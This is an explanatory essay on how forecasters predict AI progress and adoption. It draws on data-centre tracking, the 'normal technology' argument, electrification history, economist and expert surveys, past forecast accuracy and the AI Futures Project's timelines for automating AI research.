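Forecasters can see the data centre that will train a model a year or more before the model exists. Epoch AI uses satellite images to find when builders clear the land and install cooling equipment, backup generators and substations. The cooling equipment is particularly useful because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the size of the equipment indicates how much computing the site can support. Permits and utility filings add planned dates and power levels. In Wisconsin, for example, filings showed that a developer wanted about 310 megawatts during 2027 and the full 1.3 gigawatts from 2028.

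*Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* (Sims, 2026) reports that the research firm Sightline Climate counted at least 16 GW of data center capacity due to open in the US that year, of which only about 5 GW was under construction. Since a typical build takes 12 to 18 months, most of the other 11 GW was unlikely to open on time. Sightline itself was less pessimistic and expected 30% to 50% of projects to be delayed or cancelled.

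Public tracking of data centres is still incomplete. The 13 large US sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* held only about 15% of the AI computing power delivered worldwide by late 2025. Images cannot show whether a company will use a site to train a new model or to serve customers, or how much the company's algorithms have improved. Infrastructure data are therefore better for estimating the largest training run possible over the next year or two than for predicting what the resulting model can do.

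## How fast people and firms adopt AI

Even if developers build their data centres on time and run capable models in them, those models will have little economic effect until people use them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect adoption to take decades. Their view of AI as a "normal technology" is probably the best-known argument that change will be slow.

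### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay, also counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. The essay argues that AI affects society through a chain of stages, each with its own speed limits. Narayanan divides the chain into four stages in a talk with the same title.

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What limits the speed |
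|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Product development | AI code editor | Trials of how much users benefit | The gap between capability and reliability |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning time, safety |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each user | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

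Safety concerns slow AI adoption most where mistakes have serious consequences. Epic, which makes software for hospitals, built a tool to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about people, such as setting insurance prices and assessing criminal risk. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

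Safety also limits how fast a product can improve through practice. The program AlphaZero learned to beat any human at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better cars collect better data, but progress took over two decades because developers could not let unsafe cars practise freely on public roads. In offices, the obstacle is often unwritten knowledge, which an AI product may have to learn separately in each company.

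Organisations and laws can delay the adoption of a technology long after it works. US air traffic control still uses equipment from the middle of the 20th century, despite the obvious drawbacks. Narayanan also cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who predicted in 2016 that AI would outperform radiologists within five years and said that people should stop training them. Forecasters now expect radiology to grow for decades, and Narayanan does not think this is because radiologists beat AI at some particular skill.

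In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor stress that they expect AI's effects to come slowly even if capabilities keep improving rapidly. Their view should therefore be tested against how people use AI and what changes as a result, rather than whether AI can complete longer tasks or a new model disappoints.

### Electric motors in factories

The main historical support comes from electrification. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how a whole factory once ran on a single steam engine or water wheel, which turned long metal shafts under the ceilings. Leather belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the entire factory.

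The first electric motors in factories turned the existing shafts. Later, manufacturers gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft, and eventually they put a separate motor on every machine. This last arrangement produced most of the benefit, because factories no longer needed shafts. Builders could put up light, single-storey buildings and place machines in the order of the work, so materials moved through faster. Managers could also rearrange one department without stopping the others.

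Electric motors took about four decades after Edison patented the light bulb to supply half of the mechanical power in US factories. The economist Paul David found that they supplied less than 5% in 1900, two decades after the patent, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. Only 3% of homes had electric light at that time. David (1990) estimated that factories took roughly another two decades to reach 50%. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, put the share at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

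Productivity gains followed the redesign of factories more closely than the arrival of electric motors. David and Wright report that for about three decades, US manufacturing output grew less than 1 percentage point a year faster than inputs of labour and capital. Between 1919 and 1929, the gap was more than 5 points a year, and productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups.

Electricity caused only part of this surge. The war and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages in the 1920s were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade before. Employers responded by hiring more selectively and keeping workers longer. David and Wright think the surge came from the combination of the new labour market and the new factories.

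Many manufacturers waited to electrify because their old factories still worked and replacing them would not have been profitable, and because electricity was expensive until about 1914 to 1917. That part of the delay should be much shorter for AI, because customers don't need a new building to use it and many people can try it free on a computer they already own. But the time needed to work out a better way of organising work may not be much shorter, especially if models improve so quickly that a process designed around one model is soon out of date.

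### The productivity J-curve

Even firms that are reorganising successfully can look less productive at first. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) attributes this to the investments that a new general-purpose technology requires, such as training staff and designing new procedures. In national accounts, statisticians count the workers who make these investments but miss much of what those workers produce, so measured productivity is too low. When the investments later raise output, measured productivity grows too fast, because statisticians count the extra output but not the investments that helped produce it.

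Suppose a firm has 100 workers who produce 100 units of output a year. For two years, ten of them stop producing and redesign the firm's work around AI. In the third year everyone is producing again, and the new methods raise output to 110.

| Year | Output sold | Unmeasured investment | Measured productivity | Productivity with the investment counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
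| 1 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 110 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.06 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% and later jumps by 22%, but actual productivity stays level for two years and then rises by about 6%. The actual rise is lower than 10% because in year 3 the firm is using the 20 units of methods and training it built up. If interest and wear on those cost 4 units a year, the firm's inputs are 104, and its output of 110 divided by 104 is about 1.06.

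Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that, after correcting for mismeasurement linked to computer hardware and software, US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figures. Decades after companies began buying computers, those figures had still understated growth more than they had overstated it.

The J-curve shows that weak productivity figures are compatible with a later boom, but it can't predict one. If the redesign in the example had failed, the measured figures for the first two years would have been the same.

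### Users, work hours and profits

AI has reached people far faster than electricity did. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users across the company in September 2026, about 50% more than ChatGPT had in late 2025. Growth is still fast, though much slower than before. AI companies' revenue has also grown fast, and it is better evidence of serious use than the number of users, most of whom have free accounts. But revenue doesn't show what the firms paying for AI get in return.

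Narayanan and Kapoor respond to such figures by arguing that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can release a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but those people may hardly use it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* reports that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. Use rose sharply when GPT-5 began to select such a model automatically. This supports their distinction between models and products, but it also shows that a product change can remove a barrier to use very quickly.

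People also use AI at work less intensively than the headline figures suggest. Gallup (2026) found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. Suppose each daily user works with AI for one hour in an eight-hour day, and each of the other users for one hour a month. AI then assists with only about 2% of all work hours. If it makes those hours 25% more productive, total output per hour rises by about half a percent.

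These assumptions are close to an earlier estimate. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites a study in which 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The study estimated the gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which also implies a 25% gain in the hours when people used AI.

Intensity of use can grow without any change in the number of users. If the daily users in the example worked with AI for four hours a day instead of one, the economic effect would roughly quadruple, but Gallup's 16% would stay the same. Surveys of hours can also miss work that AI agents do unattended, since an employee might spend ten minutes giving instructions to an agent that then works all night.

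What people use AI for also matters. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* cites an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, often for tasks such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023.

Fewer firms than individuals use AI, proportionally. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI, with more than 60% doing so in computing and publishing. Most businesses are small, so the share of employees whose firm uses AI may be quite different. A firm also counts as a user whether it has rebuilt its main product around AI or only uses it to write an occasional advertisement.

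*The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 37% of companies surveyed reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. McKinsey surveyed a different group of companies from the Census Bureau, so the 37% and the quarter can't be combined. Profit is also an imperfect measure of AI's usefulness. If every company in an industry cuts its costs by the same amount, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers, leaving profits unchanged. Companies in the early years of the J-curve may even report lower profits because of AI. Evidence on employment is also mixed, including on whether AI has reduced employment among young people.

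The figures so far fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account of adoption, with wide use, shallow use and limited effects in that order. They give much weaker support to the claim that the rest of the transition will take decades, because shallow use in 2026 is consistent with a slow transition but would probably occur in a fast one too. OpenAI's rapid shift of research computing power to coding models suggests that at least one organisation has gone from light to heavy use very quickly.

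### Waymo's robotaxis

Driverless taxis show that capability, evidence of safety and legal permission can advance at different speeds. Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week by November 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Proving that the cars were safe took much longer than building one that could complete a trip, because serious crashes are rare and a company has to drive a very long way to measure how often they happen.

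Over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to the company's own analysis. The evidence on deaths is weaker because deaths are rare. US traffic kills a little over one person per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to cause only about three deaths over the same distance.

Regulators can withdraw permission for an AI system much faster than evidence about its safety accumulates. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after several cars drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but continued on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety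 recalls, one for a fault it could not yet fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

The regulator's decision and the injury figures are compatible. An average over 270 million miles mainly reflects how the cars perform in ordinary traffic, and an unusual situation that they handle badly every time would barely affect it. Every car also runs the same software, so one fault can appear across the whole fleet at once.

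The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that caution has been a commercial advantage among self-driving car companies. Cruise, which was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for lax safety. If that is right, regulation slowed the industry in the short run but helped the safest company win. A forecast based only on when cars could first drive themselves would have missed both effects.

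### What economists expect

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasting) and 401 members of the public to forecast the US economy. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants eight hours on average. They gave overall forecasts as well as forecasts for three scenarios of what AI would be able to do by 2030, whether or not anyone was using it.

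In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. The table gives the economists' average probability for each scenario and their median forecasts.

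| AI progress by 2030 | Probability | Yearly GDP growth, 2025–2029 | Unemployment in 2030 | Work hours using AI in 2030 | Work hours using AI in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 39% | 2.0% | 5% | 8% | 25% |
| Moderate | 47% | 2.6% | 5% | 13% | 45% |
| Rapid | 14% | 3.3% | 6% | 24% | 62% |
| Overall forecast | – | 2.5% | 5% | 10% | 40% |

Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expects people to use AI in about a quarter of their work hours in 2030. In the overall forecast, the share rises from an estimated 3% in 2024 to 40% in 2050, doubling about every seven years. Electric motors' share of factory power rose from under 5% to 50% at a similar rate, doubling about every six years.

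For 2045–2049, the economists expect growth of 3.5% a year in the rapid scenario, and the AI experts expect 5.3%. Both figures are far below the 30% or so that some economic models allow, and below what Forethought's century of progress in a decade would suggest. For comparison, the US economy grew by about 4% a year between 1951 and 1973.

The forecasts for work are more dramatic. In the rapid scenario, economists expect the share of adults who have or want a job to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. In the slow scenario it falls to 59.2%, mainly because the population is ageing. Among about 270 million people aged 16 and over, the 4.2-point difference is about 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million. Unemployment hardly rises in these forecasts because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed.

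Almost all the disagreement between the surveyed economists was about what AI would do to the economy, rather than how capable it would become. To test Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument that forecasters mostly disagree about AI's future capabilities, Karger and colleagues split the variance, a measure of spread, in the economists' forecasts of growth to 2030. Individual economists' own uncertainty accounted for about 84% of the variance, disagreement about growth within a given scenario for 16%, and disagreement about which scenario would happen for only 0.3%.

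This result depends on who took part. The likelihood of rapid AI progress matters a great deal if you think it would raise growth to 30%, but few people in the sample thought anything like that. It matters little to an economist who expects 2.6% growth in one scenario and 3.3% in another. The scenarios were also broad, so two people considering the rapid one might have imagined quite different machines. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, because most people who departed from the descriptions did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics.

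The survey is also not fully independent of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. When economists explained why capable AI would raise growth so little, their most common reason was slow and uneven adoption, and they cited electrification, cars and personal computers. If AI differs from those technologies in an important way, the economists, Narayanan and Kapoor could all be wrong for the same reason.

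### Whether AI could carry out its own adoption

One such difference is that AI might do the work of adoption itself. Factories had to wait for engineers and managers to work out how to redesign them around electric motors. A sufficiently capable AI could study how a company operates, write the software to connect its systems, test new procedures and teach the staff. OpenAI already sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help them use its models. If AI could do those engineers' jobs, every customer could have such help at once. New companies could also organise their work around AI from the start and take business from firms that were slow to change.

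Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the obstacles lie outside the AI system, so improving the system doesn't remove them. A better model can't change who is liable for a medical error or make a drug trial's patients recover sooner. They also find that AI often speeds up parts of a job that earlier software had already made efficient, while regulation or another outside constraint still delays the rest. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say this would remain true even if AI learned to improve itself, but they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong in that case.

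The reply is convincing for robotaxis. AI engineers might fix the construction-zone fault in a day, but Waymo would still have to persuade California to let its cars back on the freeway. The reply is much less convincing for work such as programming, market research or bookkeeping, where a company can often change its methods without outside approval. The main obstacles there are learning time and the cost of reorganising, which capable AI could reduce. Adoption could therefore be very fast in part of the economy while hospitals and transport change at about their usual pace.

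The share of work hours that involve AI would be an early sign of which view is right. If it passes the economists' 10% well before 2030, adoption is moving faster than they expected from their reading of history.

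## Whether forecasts are becoming clearer

If forecasts of AI were steadily improving, a government unsure how fast AI will be adopted could wait for better ones. Four tests can show whether they are improving: whether each forecaster's range narrows, different groups' forecasts converge, forecasts that have come due prove calibrated, and revisions do not move predictably in one direction.

### What the tests measure

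Narrower forecast ranges and closer agreement among forecasters are easy to observe, but they do not necessarily mean that forecasts have improved. A forecaster can narrow a range through overconfidence, and groups can converge by copying each other. Calibration is a stricter test because it compares stated probabilities with how often the events happen. Measuring it takes many resolved questions, which should not all depend on the same trend, because a forecaster who misjudges that trend will get them all wrong together.

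The test of revisions is less obvious. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AI will pass some exam by 2030, but expects to say 60% after next month's model releases. The forecaster already has reason to believe 60% and should say so now. A sound forecast therefore already contains its own expected revision:

p(now) = E[p(next)]

Here E[p(next)] is the average of the probabilities the forecaster might state next, weighted by how likely each one is. For example, suppose good results next month would raise the forecast to 70% and bad results would lower it to 20%. A forecaster who now says 40% must think good results have a 40% chance, because 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%.

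A run of revisions in one direction doesn't prove that a forecast was unsound. Someone who gives a 10% chance of an earthquake this year should lower that estimate slightly after each week without one, because there was a small chance that it would jump to 100% instead. Similarly, each year without AGI rules out the earliest dates in a forecaster's range, so without other news the median should move slightly later. Repeated moves to earlier dates are therefore more suspicious than repeated moves to later ones.

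### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The 2050 median for AGI came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025 and plans to run until 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. It can ask the same people a question again, so a change in the answers may reflect changed opinions rather than different respondents.

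The survey of April and May 2026 was the first to repeat an earlier question, about how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute uses a scale on which level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity.

| Group | Average level, mid-2025 | Average level, April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
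| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters halved, while the gap between experts and the public grew slightly. About 74% of individuals stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one level. The group seems to have been adjusting to mixed news, although one revision is not enough to show a pattern.

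Superforecasters and experts both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, but the superforecasters' median year was slightly earlier, at 2047. Both groups' dates are partly forecasts of opinion, because a system could meet the definition of AGI for some time before most of the panel accepted that it had. These figures cannot show whether the experts' 26-year range is narrowing, because that would take at least two surveys with the same question.

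The panel also forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The experts' figure implies a doubling time of about 216 days, longer than even METR's long-run estimate of 197 days for the 50% horizon. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

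The median forecast for reaching an eight-hour horizon was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. If the horizon doubled every 197 days from Mythos Preview's release, it would reach eight hours around the start of 2027.

### The disputed scenario question

LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. Respondents estimated what percentage of the panel would, at that date, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario, and the institute at first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

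Critics pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. One expert might be certain that the evidence in 2030 will be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel will call progress rapid. Another might see a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that the whole panel calls it rapid, and otherwise expect nobody to. Both would answer 23%, but only the second thinks unmistakably rapid progress is possible.

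They also objected that the slow scenario, in which AI can do about half of day-long freelance software jobs, was already ambitious, and that the survey offered nothing slower. One of the survey's authors replied that "best matching" covers outcomes beyond either end of the scale. That is a fair defence of the options, but it makes the answers harder to interpret, because a vote for "slow" could mean a good deal of progress or none. By early December 2025 the institute had changed its wording to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

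### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues since 2016. Its latest results, in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026 but date from December 2024. Each survey asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) lists the years by which researchers thought this as likely as not:

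| Survey | 50% date | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

All three revisions were towards earlier dates. If earlier and later revisions were equally likely, that would happen one time in eight, so the direction alone proves little. Most of the change also came in a single year, soon after ChatGPT's release. But the researchers should have expected their dates to drift slightly later as the years passed, and instead the median moved 19 years earlier in eight years.

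The wording of the question matters even more. In the 2024 survey, the 50% date for when AI could automate every occupation was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task. This gap is about three times the total shift in the forecast date since 2016, and the survey report could not fully explain it. It suggests that many respondents have no settled date in mind and work one out from the question they are asked.

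The sample has limits too. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts invited about 19,900 people, and roughly 10% replied. People at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts recruits from.

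Researchers disagree about whether AGI already exists. In October 2026, Cybernews polled 103 of them, loosely defining AGI as a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% thought it had already arrived and another 24% expected it within two years, while 52% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The poll is too small to support strong conclusions about the whole field. Still, if researchers who see the same systems disagree about whether AGI has arrived, more evidence may not bring their forecasts closer together.

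### Forecasts that have come due

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The outcomes of 38 questions are now known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

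| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four surprises share a cause, faster progress in language models, so they are much weaker evidence of poor calibration than four unrelated misses would be. The participants also did not underestimate technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured less than a thirtieth of what the median superforecaster expected.

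Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. The rules had an advantage because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

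Participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their views on the risks to humanity by 2100. Decision-makers therefore can't use three-year accuracy to identify the most reliable long-term forecasters.

Forecasts for a single year have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, forecasters expected 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, where they expected 62% and the result was 82%.

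### Benjamin Todd's scorecard

The writer Benjamin Todd, who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, checked a wider set of forecasts, including some of his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

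| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
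| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Effect on GDP and employment | Not yet large (most forecasters) | Not yet large |

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel about mathematics and programming, but his forecasts for both were still too low. His median forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026, however, may prove too high.

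He says his early errors came mainly from not knowing whether the faster progress after 2024 would last. He often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. On the logarithmic scale he now uses for low scores, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a model that has just managed the first step may be close to managing the second. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and he reports that his later forecasts were more accurate.

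The accurate forecasts about GDP and jobs are not evidence for one long-term view over another, because almost everyone expected AI to have little effect by 2026, including many people who expect enormous effects by 2035.

### The mathematics forecasts

The largest recorded miss was in mathematics. Todd reports that in the December 2024 AI Impacts survey, the median researcher expected AI to take until about 2054, or about 29 years, to solve a famous open problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September 2026, less than two years after the survey, and that as many as 10,000 AI agents had worked on it.

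Other forecasts were closer but still too late. In 2025, LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The most optimistic quarter of experts gave at least 81%, and the least optimistic quarter gave 30% or less. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast for *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035 as of mid-2026. Only 17 people had answered, and a solution would count only if an AI produced it independently and it appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

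One of the best forecasts used hardly any evidence. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) recalls that in 2020 the computer scientist Christian Szegedy noted that computers had overtaken people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, and concluded that they would do the same at proving theorems by 2030. Mathematicians took this for a joke, since it extended a line through two points. The forecast now looks conservative, but people remember it because it worked, and nobody keeps a list of the two-point extrapolations that failed.

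A forecaster with a median of 2054 might still have allowed a reasonable chance of 2026, so the event coming early doesn't by itself make the median wrong. Researchers, LEAP's experts and Todd all leaned towards later dates, which is stronger evidence of a shared error. Todd thinks he overestimated the gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Anyone whose AGI forecast assumes the same gap has reason to revise that forecast too.

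### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published a scenario called *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) in which AI automates its own research and becomes superhuman during 2027. According to a later note on the scenario, 2027 was their most likely single year, but their median dates were somewhat later because the possible dates stretch much further after 2027 than before it. In December 2025 the group released a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than its previous model had.

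The group's forecasts use several milestones, which people often confuse:

- **Automated Coder:** the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers with no AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and so can automate all white-collar work.

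*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) gives separate forecasts by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead of when an Automated Coder will arrive, assuming that development goes as fast as is technically possible.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
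| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Their favourite method extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the method assumes that the excess over 1 doubles at a steady rate. If u is today's uplift, U the uplift of an Automated Coder and T the doubling time, the wait is:

T × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median values are u = 2, U = 20 and T = 5 months. The excess has to double about 4.2 times to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months and gives a date of May 2028. The result depends heavily on today's uplift, u, which nobody has measured well. If u is 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in April, the date becomes September 2027. If it is 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the date becomes spring 2030.

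The group compared this with extrapolations of METR's time horizon and of AI companies' revenue, and all three gave similar dates. It also judged that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*.

Then METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the group's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028.

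The change is larger than "back to 2027" suggests. In April 2025 the group considered 2027 only the most likely single year, and now it considers 2027 more likely than not. Kokotajlo's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved about a year earlier in under three months, from near the end of 2028. Comparing the new date with his August date for an Automated Coder, November 2027, would hide this shift because the milestones are different.

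### How the November forecast works

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Method | What it assumes | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments) | Recent progress continues without speeding up further | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Self-reported productivity gains keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
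| Automation levels | Anthropic's research tasks keep becoming more automated at the recent rate | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | Each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index keeps adding more speed than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only simulated futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 count | February 2027 |

The filtered model gives the earliest date, which also warrants the most caution. The full model simulates many futures with different settings, and the group kept only those that matched METR's result. With Kokotajlo's settings, the matching simulations were among the fastest 4%. If the model failed because its settings were too cautious, filtering is a sensible correction. But if its equations are wrong, the remaining simulations may match November's result for the wrong reasons and forecast 2027 badly. The group reached no firm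 conclusion about the cause of the error. When it also required simulations to show a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, the forecast dates moved later.

Five methods give similar dates, but several of them use data from or about one company, Anthropic, so their agreement is less reassuring than it seems. METR also said it would not be surprised if the total acceleration were only 1.3-fold. In that case, the same calculation would put AI's part at about 1.2-fold, and much of the reason for the revision would disappear. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the people raising the alarm as a small world in which many know each other, so revisions they make together are closer to one judgement than to many.

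### How far apart the groups are

| Forecasters | Asked | Milestone | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Around 2028 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Panel majority agrees that AGI exists | 2047, if it happens by 2100 |
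| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Panel majority agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens by 2100 |

LEAP's AGI has to beat only a 90th-percentile professional, which is easier than beating top experts, although it also has to be commercially available at a limited cost. The panel still expects it about two decades later than the AI Futures Project expects the harder milestone. AI researchers also give an earlier date than LEAP, even though their milestone includes physical work and LEAP's doesn't. Some of the disagreement may be due to timing, because LEAP's forecasts came before the Navier–Stokes solution and METR's report. LEAP's next AGI forecasts should show how much of the disagreement timing explains.

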